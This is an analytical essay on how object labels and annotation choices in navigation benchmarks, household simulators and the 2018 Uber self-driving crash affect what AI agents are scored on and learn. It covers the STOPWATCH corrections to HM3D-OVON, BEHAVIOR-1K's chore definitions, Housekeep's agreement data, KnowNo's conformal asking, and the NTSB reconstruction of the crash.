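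Two episodes by the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 show how this happens. In one, it stopped in front of an unlabelled television, and the nearest labelled one was 11.3 metres away. In the other, it stopped beside a kitchen island with the sink in plain view. The sink was labelled correctly, but all its viewpoints were on other sides of the island, the nearest a walk of 1.61 metres away. Labelling the television would fix the first episode, while the second requires more viewpoints for the sink.

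Opus 5.5 failed 63 of its 300 episodes at the one-metre tolerance. According to an audit by Zhou and colleagues, it had the target in view in 39 of them, was still searching in 16, had gone to the wrong target in 5 and could not have reached the goal in 2. Only one failure was due to a disputed category.

That single case is weak evidence that disputes are rare, because the auditor was also Opus 5.5. It worked separately from the navigating agent, but no human checked its verdicts. If the model tends to call a stool a chair, it will do so both when navigating and when reviewing the images, and the auditor will file the episode under "target in view" instead of "disputed category". Having the target in view also doesn't prove that the agent walked up to it, since an agent could see a bed through a doorway and stop too early.

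Still, Opus 5.5's judgments affect the volunteers' scores only in the column that gives credit for visibility. Together with the two earlier audits, the scores suggest that missing labels and badly placed viewpoints cause more false failures than ambiguous objects do, at least with short lists of goals.

### Couch, sofa and 2,406 other names

Longer lists bring back the problem of double names. *HM3D-OVON* (Yokoyama, Ramrakhya and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark with 379 goal categories, using the names that annotators had given to objects in HM3D. It was meant to test whether an agent could find anything a person might ask for, including things it had never been sent to find in training.

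In *STOPWATCH* (October 2026), Liu, Tian and colleagues examined the object names behind this benchmark and two others like it. Annotators had typed the names freely, with no shared convention, so the same kind of object appeared under different spellings and synonyms. An agent looking for a couch could stop at one and fail because its label was "sofa". The same happened with pictures and paintings. This kind of failure can occur only in a building where both names are used, because an episode's target is always a name that occurs in the building.

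Liu and colleagues made three changes. First, they merged 2,408 raw labels into 540 classes and counted a stop at any object in the goal's class as a success. Second, they checked the annotations by hand for missing and wrong labels and dropped the affected episodes, which reduced the part of HM3D-OVON with unfamiliar goals from 3,000 episodes to 2,309. Finally, they replaced the viewpoints, so that an agent had to stop within 0.25 metres of a position from which the goal filled more than 5% of the image.

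The table gives the success rates on that part of the benchmark. DAgRL is the agent that Yokoyama and colleagues trained as a baseline, and StopWatch is Liu and colleagues' system. In StopWatch, one model writes which objects are in view and how far away the goal is, and a second model uses this to choose the next move. In the last row, the second model gets the correct information from the annotations instead.

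| Agent | Official test | Corrected test | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAgRL | 21.0% | 26.0% | +5.0 |
| Nav-R² | 27.4% | 34.0% | +6.6 |
| Uni-NaVid | 32.1% | 41.0% | +8.9 |
| VLFM | 39.0% | 52.8% | +13.8 |
| LightNav-0 | 47.5% | 60.8% | +13.3 |
| StopWatch | 53.9% | 69.6% | +15.7 |
| StopWatch with correct information | 72.6% | 91.6% | +19.0 |

Liu and colleagues point to the gains of 13, 16 and 19 points in the last three rows. They argue that a stronger agent gains more because it makes more valid stops that the official test rejects. They conclude that the official score "rewards matching the annotators' naming, not finding the goal".

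The names are only one of the three things that changed, though, and dropping episodes can raise a percentage without any new successes. LightNav-0's 47.5% of 3,000 episodes is about 1,425 successes, and its 60.8% of 2,309 is about 1,404. StopWatch's success counts are about 1,617 and 1,606. If these agents failed every dropped episode under the official test, the smaller number of episodes would explain the whole rise. It would also explain why stronger agents gained more points, since dividing by a smaller number raises every score by the same proportion.

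They probably didn't fail all of those episodes, and another experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that the new test itself makes a difference. They gave a similar agent the correct information and ran it on all 3,000 episodes, with the merged names and the new viewpoints. It succeeded in 89.3% of them, compared with 72.6% for the agent in the last row of the table under the official test. The two agents had different training, so the gap of about 17 points is only approximate, but it can't come from dropped episodes. However, this agent is told when it is close to an acceptable object. For agents that rely on a camera, it isn't clear how much of the gain is due to the names. Running the same agents on the same episodes and changing only the names would settle this.

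The new viewpoints may hide some of the benefit of merging names, because they make the test harder for some agents. On the six-goal HM3D test, which has few synonyms to merge, Uni-NaVid's score fell from 62.5% to 49.0% in the corrected version, and LightNav-0's fell from 80.6% to 77.7%.

All seven rows of the table are in the same order under both tests, so a researcher who used the official score to pick the best agent would have picked the same one. StopWatch comes from the team that wrote the new test, but it also led under the old one. Its lead over LightNav-0 grew from 6.4 points under the old test to 8.8 under the new one.

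The naming problem will matter more as agents improve. Liu and colleagues also tested the program that had produced their training demonstrations, which explores until it can approach an object in the goal's class. It scored 96% on the corrected test and 72% on the official one. They attribute the difference to stops at objects that count as the goal under their merged classes but not under the official test. An agent that finds the goal almost every time could therefore score only about 72% on the official test. To do much better, it would have to guess whether the annotator of that building had written "couch" or "sofa". No agent in the table that relies on a camera is close to that limit yet.

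Merging is the right way to fix double names, but the result is still a single-label ontology, with 540 classes instead of 2,408 names. Somebody had to decide which words meant the same thing, and an object that falls between two classes still gets only one label. Where labels were wrong or missing, Liu and colleagues removed the affected episodes rather than relabel the objects. On the Matterport3D test with 21 goals, fewer than half of the 2,195 episodes remained after all the exclusions. For their two new benchmarks, they also excluded goal names too broad to specify a type of object, a description that fits "seating".

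### What agents learn from the names

Researchers often train agents with the same labels and nearly the same success test that the benchmarks use. Ramrakhya and colleagues, for instance, rewarded their agent only for success, so it received no reward for stopping at an unlabelled sofa in a training building.

Some rewards depend on the label at every step. Yokoyama and colleagues trained one of their agents with the reward

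$$r_t = \begin{cases} 2.5 & \text{if the agent succeeds} \\ -\Delta_{\text{dtg}} - 0.01 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{dtg}}$ is the change in the agent's distance to the nearest goal since the previous step. Moving closer to the goal makes the change negative and the reward positive.

Suppose the goal is "couch". A couch labelled "sofa" is two metres in front of the agent, and one labelled "couch" is ten metres behind it. Walking to the nearer one takes 8 steps and increases the distance to the official goal by 2 metres, so the agent receives −2 − 8 × 0.01 = −2.08. If it turns round, which takes 6 steps, and walks 9 metres to get within a metre of the other couch, it receives about 9 − 42 × 0.01 + 2.5 = 11.08. A person who wanted to sit down would prefer the nearer couch, but the agent learns to walk away from it if it can see a difference between the two. If it can't,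 it learns only that stopping at a couch is sometimes rewarded and sometimes not.

That example needs a building with both labels. If an annotator used "sofa" throughout, no episode in that building has "couch" as its goal, so the agent loses nothing there by treating the words alike. Over many buildings, it may see similar furniture under both names and learn that the two words can mean the same thing. Liu and colleagues make this point in favour of the messy labels, saying that variety in the names "helps training by exposing the model to a broader vocabulary", even though it harms evaluation. This is plausible, but their experiments don't test it directly, because they remove parts of the system and not the variety of names.

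HM3D-OVON provides some indirect evidence, because Yokoyama and colleagues grouped the test goals by how familiar their names were. They trained agents on 280 categories. The test goals include 79 names from training, 50 close relatives of those names (such as "sofa" for an agent trained on "couch") and 49 names unlike any in training. The researchers used a language model to sort the new names into the last two groups by similarity of meaning. All the test buildings were new to the agent.

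DAgRL was trained first to imitate a program that was given the locations of the labelled goals, and then with a reward for success. Its success rate was 41.3% for familiar goals, about 29% for near-synonyms (11.9 points lower) and about 18% for unfamiliar names (23.0 points lower).

Scoring could explain part of the drop for synonyms, since the test rejects a stop at an object with the other name. But the agent's behaviour also changed. It saw the goal but ignored it in 2.6% of episodes with familiar names, 8.6% with near-synonyms and 16.8% with unfamiliar names. It reached the goal, left and stopped somewhere else in 2.2%, 11.4% and 17.8% of episodes, respectively. Correcting the score won't fix these failures, because an agent that leaves a properly labelled sofa has learned too little about the word "sofa".

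This weakness looks larger under the corrected test. Under the official test, Liu and colleagues measured DAgRL at 44.8% on familiar names and 21.0% on unfamiliar ones, a gap of about 24 points. Under the corrected test, it scored 60.7% and 26.0%, a gap of about 35 points. The two groups contain different objects and lost different numbers of episodes, so names can't account for the whole gap. Some unfamiliar goals may be smaller or harder to find. Still, the official test apparently rejected many good stops at familiar objects, which made DAgRL's performance on the two groups look more similar than it was.

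Yokoyama and colleagues added a ready-made object detector trained on many more classes, along with a separate program for walking up to whatever it detected. DAgRL still did the exploring. The combined agent scored 38.5% on familiar names, 39.0% on near-synonyms and 37.1% on unfamiliar ones, so the drop almost disappeared. This supports the view that agents benefit from seeing many names, although the detector had also trained on more images and more kinds of object, which may also have helped.

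Training on one set of annotations can also narrow what a model reports. For the part of StopWatch that describes the scene, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B, a general vision-language model, to reproduce the annotators' labels. Training raised the F1 score of its object lists from 48.6 to 71.3, which means that overall the lists matched the annotations more closely, counting both labelled objects left out and other objects added. But the share of visible goals (the objects the agent was searching for) that the model reported fell from 83.2% to 77.9%.

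The trained model was still more useful overall. When Liu and colleagues supplied the correct distance to the goal, the agent succeeded in 78.6% of episodes with the trained model and 66.0% with the original. The original model produced more goals that weren't in the annotations, which led the agent to stop in the wrong places. Some may have been reasonable names that the annotators hadn't used, but others were surely mistakes, and the F1 score doesn't distinguish between them.

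OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with no training on these labels, had an F1 score of 58.6, but its output included 95.9% of visible goals. With Astra, the agent succeeded in 81.4% of episodes, so evidently the agent didn't need lists that matched the annotators' to find things. Even Astra's fastest version was about nine times slower per step than the smaller model, so a robot that has to move quickly might still do better with the smaller model and its learned conventions.

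General-purpose models can also do the whole task without special training. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, Opus 5.5 received only a short briefing, a camera view and a few movement commands. At a one-metre tolerance, it scored 80% and 88% on the two HM3D benchmarks and 69% on Matterport3D, while the volunteers scored 85%, 89% and 71%. Zhou and colleagues could not check whether the models had seen these benchmarks in training. If they had not, the models learned what a sofa is from a much wider range of text and images, and the benchmarks' labels affect their scores more than their behaviour.

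None of these methods preserves disagreement about a single object. *FOM-Nav* (Chabal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. Its system uses a map of the objects a robot has seen, and for each object the map stores a probability for every category, averaged over successive views. A low padded seat might be rated 55% stool and 45% chair. These probabilities have the form of a soft label, but they are an image model's estimates, not the shares of people who would use each word. The system then passes only the most probable name, along with the object's appearance and position, to the model that decides where to go. If the robot is looking for a chair, that model receives the name "stool" for the seat, and only the seat's appearance can still suggest that it might be a chair.

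## What objects are for and where they belong: household simulators

An ObjectNav agent only has to reach an object, such as a sofa. In a household simulator, the agent also has to do things with objects, such as washing a cup or putting the shopping away. The simulator's designers must therefore decide what each kind of object is for, where it belongs and when a chore is finished. People's habits differ in all three respects, and a few research teams have measured how much.

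### The uses of a chair

AI2-THOR's rule that a cup can go on an ottoman but not on a footstool comes from a list of properties for each object type. Ai2's current documentation includes these four:

| Property | What it means |
|---|---|
| Pickupable | The agent can carry the object, put it down, drop it or throw it |
| Receptacle | Other objects can go on or in it, if they fit |
| Breakable | A hard enough knock breaks it, and it stays broken until the scene restarts |
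| Dirtyable | It has a clean state and a dirty state, and the agent can switch between them |

These properties leave out most of what people do with a chair. In Ai2's table for version 2.1.0, which AI2-THOR's release history dates to September 2019, the rows for chairs, curtains, paintings and posters are all "no" in all ten columns. An agent could lay a jumper on an armchair, which was a receptacle, but not on a dining chair. The current documentation adds a property, Moveable, for things too big to carry that an agent can still push. That would suit a chair, but there is still no property for sitting or standing on something.

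Agrawal, Prabhakar and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Reasoning and Object Planning for Household Embodied Agents*, asked volunteers to match 100 of the simulator's objects with 22 possible uses. In the resulting list, a chair is good for comfort, for putting things on and for gaining height, while vases, cups and kettles are good for carrying things. But in the 2019 table, a vase can't hold water, while a wine bottle can hold water, coffee or wine. Under those rules, the ALFRED agent that was marked down for choosing a wine bottle instead of a vase had chosen the only one of the two that could hold water for flowers.

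The dirty state is just as selective, applying to only nine object types in the 2019 table: beds, bowls, cloths, cups, mirrors, mugs, pans, plates and pots. Toilets, worktops and knives cannot become dirty. For a bed, "dirty" means that the covers are messy, so an unmade bed and a greasy pan are in the same state. Some people leave the covers turned back to air the bed, but an agent that learned to clean anything in the dirty state would make it. Running water cleans a dirty bowl at once, without soap. AI2-THOR's *Object State Changes* describes the relevant actions as making an object "look" dirty or clean, which is a fair description of the property.

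Every property needs code and often a new 3D model, so Ai2 built the ones its users were likely to need. The missing properties matter when someone treats the list as a description of what objects are for.

People agree fairly well on which uses an object has, but less on which objects suit a particular task, such as reheating coffee. Among Agrawal and colleagues' volunteers, agreement was 89.2% on the first question and 81.0% on the second. A candle, for instance, is a source of heat but a poor way to warm soup. The volunteers were students and researchers, so a wider group might have agreed less.

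Agrawal and colleagues then turned the answers into multiple-choice questions, each with one correct option, and tested language models on them. Google's PaLM, a model now long out of date, chose the right object for a task in 65.0% of questions with five options. After brief training on 400 of the questions, it reached 68.2%. It may have gained some common sense or learned these volunteers' preferences, and the test can't distinguish the two because its answers come from the same volunteers.

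### In or on

Software for simulated homes has several ways of distinguishing a mug in a cupboard from a mug on a desk. Inform 7 is a programming language for text games, with source code that reads like English. In an example from *Kinds*, a page of its manual, an author writes that a billiards table is in a gazebo, a trophy cup is on the table and a pistol is in the cup. Inform 7 infers from the prepositions that the table is a supporter (something that holds objects on top) and the cup is a container. A cardboard box with nothing in it becomes a plain "thing" unless the author states that it is a container, because the category depends on what the author wrote about the box and not on what cardboard boxes are like.

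In Inform 7, an object can't be both a container and a supporter, because kinds form a tree in which each has one parent, much like the classes in Simula 67. *The Physical World Model*, the annotated code behind these rules, describes the problem this caused with vehicles, since people sit in some and on others. Inform's designers made vehicles a kind of container, so anyone who wants a vehicle to ride on has to load an extension.

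The tree isn't the only reason for the limit. In the previous version of Inform, container and supporter were attributes that a programmer switched on for each object, so the tree didn't prevent an object from having both. The manual for that version still ruled out the combination.

Game authors run into this with ordinary furniture. In *Containers and supporters conundum*, a post on a text-game forum, an author asks how to make a crate that the player can hide in or turn over and stand on. Inform 7's *Furniture* solves a similar problem, a chest with a flat lid. It makes the chest from two objects, a container and a supporter attached to it, and adds rules that pass each command to the right one. If the player puts a card on the chest, the card goes on the lid, and the player has to take it off before opening the chest. An author can also create a shared parent for both kinds, as Inform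 7's *Fallout Enclosure* shows, so that one rule applies to either, but each object still has to be a container or a supporter.

TextWorld, a Microsoft toolkit that generates text games for training agents, builds its games on Inform 7 and keeps its separate kinds for containers and supporters. ALFWorld uses TextWorld to present AI2-THOR's rooms as text, but its original command for putting something down combined the two kinds by having the agent "put" an object "in/on" a receptacle. AI2-THOR itself also has one property, Receptacle, for both, but makes an exception for sinks. Like the chest and lid, the sink and its basin are separate objects, so that an agent can put the soap on the edge instead of in the water.

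An agent that plays games with separate kinds for containers and surfaces has to learn which nouns go with "in" and which with "on". Some of that is knowledge about the world, and some is only English usage, such as sitting in an armchair but on a stool. With ALFWorld's combined command, the agent doesn't have to learn this. Nothing is lost for a desk, but if someone wants the bread on top of the microwave rather than inside it, the agent can't specify that, and it gets no practice at noticing the difference.

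### A chore as a formula

The agent also needs to know when it has finished. *BEHAVIOR-1K* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 1,000 household activities, each with a precise definition of success. To choose the activities, the team asked 1,461 people in the United States how much they would like a robot to do various things for them. Scrubbing the bathroom floor ranked near the top and playing games near the bottom. People without technical training then wrote the definitions in BDDL, a logical language the team had developed for *BEHAVIOR* (2021), a benchmark of 100 activities.

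A task definition in BEHAVIOR lists the objects, where they start and which conditions must hold at the end. The conditions are built from predicates, which are statements such as "the candle is inside the cabinet" that are true or false at any moment. According to the documentation, only the final state counts, however the agent gets there.

In BEHAVIOR's *Putting Away Halloween Decorations*, the agent has to put two pumpkins and three candles in any of the living room's cabinets, close every cabinet and leave a cauldron next to a table. In logical notation, the goal is

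$$
\begin{aligned}
&\forall x \in \text{Pumpkins} \cup \text{Candles}\;\; \exists c \in \text{Cabinets}:\ \text{inside}(x, c) \\
\wedge\;\; &\forall c \in \text{Cabinets}:\ \text{closed}(c) \\
\wedge\;\; &\exists t \in \text{Tables}:\ \text{nextto}(\text{cauldron}, t)
\end{aligned}
$$

where ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is at least one" and ∧ means "and". The formula is flexible in one respect, since any cabinet will do. But it also has the cauldron standing in the living room after the decorations are supposedly away. Perhaps the cauldron was too big for the cabinets, or perhaps the person who wrote the definition likes having a cauldron about. An agent that found room for it in a cabinet and shut the door would fail.

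Li and colleagues collected one definition per activity, so the benchmark has no record of what a second person would have written. Five experienced annotators checked the definitions and gave them an average rating of 4.98 out of 5 for reasonableness. This shows that the definitions are sensible, but it is weak evidence of agreement, because someone who finds a definition reasonable might still store their own cauldron in the attic.

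"Clean" also depends on who wrote the definition. The 2021 benchmark had only two kinds of dirt, dust and stains. BEHAVIOR-1K has many, with rules for what removes each one. Paint needs a solvent, for example, and rust needs emery paper or a whetstone. The rule for rust also covers tarnish and patina, the greenish or brown film on old metal. The rule doesn't require anyone to remove patina, since each chore's definition specifies what has to be removed. But an agent that learned from many such chores to rub off whatever emery paper removes would also strip the patina that collectors of antique bronze often pay extra for.

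Borderline states were also a problem. In the 2021 benchmark, opening a window a crack changed it from "not open" to "open", which could complete a chore. Li and colleagues replaced this with two predicates, open and closed, with a gap between them where neither is true. They did the same for filled and empty. The people who write the definitions still see only one word for each pair, so the software treats a bin they describe as "not filled" as "empty". Li and colleagues call this a strong assumption but generally a safe one, because people rarely mention the obvious. Someone who only meant that the bin shouldn't be overflowing gets a stricter chore than they intended.

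The categories limit what people can write in a chore's definition. A definition can refer to a broad class, such as "five pieces of fruit" instead of two apples and three bananas, and the simulator then picks suitable objects. To make sure that every chore is possible, a broad class has only the properties that all its members share. If one kind of container is a cloth bag, which can't hold water, no definition can ask for "a container" full of water. In ordinary speech, a person can say "put some water in something" and rely on the listener not to choose the cloth bag.

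When Li and colleagues tested learning algorithms on the benchmark, the algorithms needed a lot of built-in knowledge to solve even a single activity. Disputes about cauldrons can't have affected those scores much. They would matter more for a capable agent that trains on these goals, since it would be rewarded for following one person's definition.

### Where people put things

In BEHAVIOR's *Storing Food* task, the agent must move oatmeal, crisps, olive oil and sugar from the kitchen worktop into the cabinets. Many cooks keep olive oil beside the stove, but an agent that left it there would fail the task.

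Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues (2022) collected evidence on how far people agree about where household objects belong. In their benchmark, *Housekeep*, an agent has to work out for itself which objects in an untidy house are out of place. To decide what counts as tidy, they recruited 372 people online. Each person saw an object and a room, such as a salt shaker and a kitchen, and sorted the room's furniture and other surfaces into three groups: where the object belongs after tidying, where it might lie before tidying, and where it is unlikely to be at all. Ten people judged each pairing of 268 kinds of object with 17 kinds of room.

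Kant and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar{P} - \bar{P}_e}{1 - \bar{P}_e}$$

Here $\bar{P}$ is the share of pairs of answers that match and $\bar{P}_e$ is the share that would match by chance. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance. About 90% of the data had "fair to moderate" agreement, which on the usual scale means a kappa between roughly 0.2 and 0.6. Even this overstates the agreement, because Kant and colleagues first dropped the two answers out of ten that agreed least with the others. They conclude that the data is a high-quality source of ground truth, but it is at least as good a record of how much people differ.

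Kant and colleagues' participants agreed more about tools, stationery and sports equipment than about fruit, medicines and packaged food. The food chore in BEHAVIOR-1K thus has one fixed answer for a type of object that particularly divided them.

Housekeep counts a place as correct if more than half the annotators put it in the "after tidying" group. This is a majority label, but for each place separately, so an object can have several correct places or none. The benchmark also reports a second score, the share of annotators who accept the place where the agent left the object, which is a soft label. Suppose ten people judge three places for a bottle of olive oil:

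| Place | People who accept it | Majority score | Soft score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet | 9 of 10 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Open shelf | 6 of 10 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Beside the stove | 4 of 10 | 0 | 0.4 |

An agent rewarded with the majority score has no reason to prefer the cabinet to the shelf, while one rewarded with the soft score learns to choose the cabinet, which is the best guess in a stranger's house. The difference could be serious for medicines. If six people in ten would keep tablets on a low bathroom shelf and the other four have small children, the majority score treats the shelf as fully acceptable. The soft score is better, but it still gives every objection the same weight, whether the reason is a child's safety or a cluttered shelf.

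Neither score helps someone who keeps their oil beside the stove. An agent trained on the soft score would put the bottle in the cabinet every day, because nine out of ten people would be happy with it there. Keeping the disagreement makes the agent better at guessing what people generally want, but gives it no information about this owner's habits.

Kant and colleagues' own agent, which used a language model to decide where objects go, had too much trouble with basic tasks for any of this to appear in its results. It put 30% of objects in a correct place when it had trained on objects of that kind, and 23% when it had not.

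### Learning one person's shelves

One way to get the missing information is to look at where the owner has already put things. *TidyBot* (2023) describes a robot that does this with a language model. The model receives a list of objects, a list of places and a few examples of what goes where, and summarises the examples as general rules that it can apply to new objects.

In one of the examples, dried figs and macadamia nuts go in a plastic box, vinegar and peanut oil on the middle rack, a protein bar and a chocolate bar on the shelf, and cornmeal on the top rack. A person or a good language model reading this would guess that bottles go on the middle rack and snack bars on the shelf, and would put a new bottle of soy sauce on the middle rack. The result is a small ontology, with categories such as "bottles" and "snack bars", based on one household's choices rather than a vote among strangers.

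A handful of examples leaves some cases open. A packet of raisins presumably belongs with the figs, but a bag of walnut flour could go with the nuts or with the cornmeal. The herbal tea may be on the table because it belongs there, or because the owner was about to drink it. In a home with two people, the examples may come from both. If one keeps the peanut oil on the rack and the other keeps it by the stove, a summary with one place per object has to leave out one person's habit, just as a majority label does.

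Agrawal and colleagues point out that they assumed an agent may use any object it finds, although a person may have deliberately left something where it is and not want it disturbed. RobotAgentBench's household memory, which records where belongings go, avoids this problem if somebody has written down the relevant rule. Otherwise the robot has to guess or ask.

### Robots that ask

A robot that asked about every object would be little help, so a robot needs a way to tell which cases are doubtful enough to ask about. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) introduces KnowNo, a method for doing this in robots that plan with a language model. KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns a model's confidence scores into a set of options that includes the right one at a guaranteed rate.

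Take a robot whose owner says "put my jumper away". The language model lists some possible actions and gives each a probability:

| Option | Probability |
|---|---|
| Put it in the wardrobe | 0.45 |
| Put it in the laundry basket | 0.35 |
| Leave it on the chair | 0.15 |
| Put it in a drawer | 0.05 |

These numbers are invented, and so are the ones below, but the procedure is the standard one. Language models can be badly overconfident, so 0.45 may not mean what it appears to mean. The designers therefore calibrate the model beforehand on instructions for which they know the right answer. Suppose they have 99 of them. For each, they calculate

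$$s_i = 1 - p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the right answer. A high score means that the model was doubtful about the truth. To include the right answer at least 90% of the time, they sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position $0.9 \times (99 + 1) = 90$. If this score is 0.75, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least $1 - 0.75 = 0.25$.

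For the jumper, the wardrobe and the laundry basket both pass. Since more than one option remains, the robot asks which the owner would like. If the wardrobe had scored 0.85 and everything else below 0.25, the robot would have gone ahead without asking.

The guarantee assumes that the new instruction is of the same sort as the 99 old ones. Its score is then equally likely to fall in any of the 100 possible positions among them, so the chance that it is no higher than the 90th score is at least 90%. Whenever it is no higher, the right answer is in the set. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poor. A poor model gets a lower cut-off, so more options pass and the robot asks more often. *Robots That Ask For Help* adds that the method keeps the sets as small as possible on average, which limits the number of questions.

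The guarantee depends on whose answers are used for calibration. The robot's set will usually include what the owner wants if the 99 right answers are the owner's own, but what most people want if they are majority labels. With majority labels, someone who always airs a jumper on the chair before wearing it again could find it in the laundry basket day after day. The robot wouldn't ask first if the model was confident in the majority's answer, because that confidence doesn't measure whether the owner disagrees with the majority.

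The 90% is also an average over all instructions, so a robot could meet it while being right every time about cutlery and wrong most of the time about clothes. The guarantee no longer holds if the robot moves to a new home where the instructions don't resemble the old ones.

The method also treats all errors alike. Putting a clean jumper in the laundry basket creates some extra washing, while throwing it out means the owner loses it, but each counts as one mistake toward the permitted 10%. Designers can require 99% instead of 90%, but this leads to more questions about harmless things. They could also set a stricter limit for actions that nobody can undo, which would at least make the ranking of errors explicit. The threshold for discarding a magazine was an example of how to work out such a limit.

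Asking what the residents want is useful only if somebody can answer and the robot can act on the answer. Neither BEHAVIOR-1K's formulas nor Housekeep's majority rule rewards the agent for finding out what the residents want, and many training environments for language agents don't reward asking either. Acting on the answer can also be a problem. If the owner says to leave the jumper on the chair, a robot in the 2019 version of AI2-THOR can do so only if the jumper is already there. Once the robot has picked it up, it can only drop it from above the chair.

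## Changing labels in traffic: the 2018 Uber crash

The label that self-driving software gives an object can determine whether the car brakes. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In the 5.6 seconds before the impact, the software switched several times between labelling her a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never labelled her a pedestrian.

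The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the seconds before the crash from the car's recorded data in its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Anyone watching would have called Herzberg a pedestrian, so the car's labels were wrong, and human label variation played no part. But the car reacted to those labels under a scheme that gave each object one class at a time and each class its own rules.

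### A goal for each class

The car, a Volvo XC90, carried radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. When these sensors detected something, the software tracked it, estimated its speed and direction, and classified it as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown. The part of the software that planned the car's movements received this label along with the object's position, so the category reached the agent through observation, one of the four possible routes.

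The software then predicted where the object would go from its tracking history (the positions already recorded) and a goal that depended on its class. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane usually got the goal of continuing along that lane. An object in the class "other" got no goal. The software treated it as standing still and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

The software didn't assign a goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk either. It could still use a pedestrian's measured speed and direction to predict that they would cross, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

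The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* says that when an object's label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions and predicted its path as if it had just appeared. This makes some sense, because a new label may mean that the sensors have picked up a different object. But it also meant that an object the software found hard to classify kept losing its history.

### From first detection to impact

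Herzberg was crossing from the left, and the car was in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph. The first label came from the radar and the rest from the lidar.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Several switches between vehicle and other | Standing still after each switch, otherwise along the left lane |
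| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the software always predicted that Herzberg would stay out of the car's way. It then planned to steer around her on the right. That would have worked for a stationary object, but she was walking to the right, and 0.3 seconds later there was no longer room to pass her. The software registered an emergency and, by design, delayed braking for one second. It then sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually. The human operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

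### What her earlier positions would have shown

The NTSB's measurements are detailed enough for a rough check on what the software threw away. At first detection, Herzberg was about 3 metres from the kerb of the central reservation. At 3.9 seconds she had just entered the left through lane, whose near edge was about 6 metres from that kerb. She had therefore walked about 3 metres sideways in 1.7 seconds. If she continued at the same speed, her distance from the kerb when the car arrived would be

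$$6 + \frac{3}{5.6 - 3.9} \times 3.9 \approx 13 \text{ metres}$$

The car's lane was about 10 to 14 metres from the kerb, so this simple prediction puts her in front of the car. The positions are approximate, but the result doesn't depend much on them. Any steady speed between about 1.1 and 2.1 metres per second would have taken her into that lane.

But at 3.9 seconds, the software had only the positions it had recorded in the 0.3 seconds since the label last changed. She had moved about half a metre in that time. For an object labelled "vehicle", that much movement was consistent with a car drifting within its lane, and the software predicted that she would follow the lane. At 2.5 seconds, it had a tenth of a second of history, during which she had moved less than 20 centimetres.

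The car still had room to stop at both of these moments. Uber limited the software's braking to 7 m/s² and limited how quickly the braking could build up. From 45 mph, the car would have needed about 42 metres to stop, including about 26 while its braking built up to the limit. It was 74 metres from the point of impact at 3.9 seconds and about 46 metres away at 2.5 seconds. If the software had kept her full history, it could have predicted the crossing at 4.2 seconds, at 3.9 or at any later label change until about 2.5, and still stopped within its normal limits. By 1.5 seconds it was too late to stop, though braking would have reduced the speed of the impact.

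A soft label alone wouldn't have shown that the pedestrian was crossing the road. Suppose the software had rated her 50% vehicle, 30% bicycle and 20% other. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would move along the lane and that "other" objects would stay still, so no mixture of those predictions would have her walking across. A soft label could have helped indirectly, because it changes by degrees and the software would have had no clear moment to discard her tracking history.

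Keeping the correct label would have helped, because the software could then have used the victim's measured speed. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude Toward Safety* reported that the software could classify people as pedestrians only near a crosswalk. The NTSB's final analysis contradicts this, stating that the software could identify pedestrians but would not assign them the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk.

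### Where people are supposed to cross

The scheme assumed that people cross at crosswalks. The nearest ones were about 115 metres north of the crash and 820 metres south. The road's wide landscaped median had brick paving that looked like a path, and signs prohibiting people from crossing there. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks.

Uber knew that people jaywalked, but it had not given its software a goal that fitted pedestrians like Herzberg. Its operator training covered jaywalkers and used motorised dummies to simulate pedestrians. Operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers while the software was driving, and the company's cars had travelled this route about 50,000 times.

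Herzberg crossed where Arizona law prohibited it, and tests found methamphetamine in her blood at a level that strongly indicated impairment. The NTSB lists her crossing among the contributing factors. But laws about where people may cross don't reliably predict where they will, and Arizona also requires drivers to take care to avoid pedestrians on any road.

The software predicted that pedestrians would cross only at crosswalks, which gave less protection to people who crossed elsewhere. This imposed value could enter the car's behaviour without anyone at Uber deciding that jaywalkers mattered less. The class "other" also reduced protection. The software predicted that these objects, which it was least able to identify, would stay where they were, although uncertainty about an object is normally a reason to leave it more room.

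### The operator, the brakes and the company

The NTSB's statement of probable cause cites the operator's failure to watch the road because she was visually distracted by her phone, which was streaming a television show. The statement doesn't mention classification. The operator looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and up again about 1 second before. The board estimates that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

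The board cites research showing that people are very poor at watching an automated system for failures, and that they get worse as the system becomes more reliable. Uber had also made the job harder by going from two operators per car to one in autumn 2017 and by rarely checking the recordings from the cameras that faced them.

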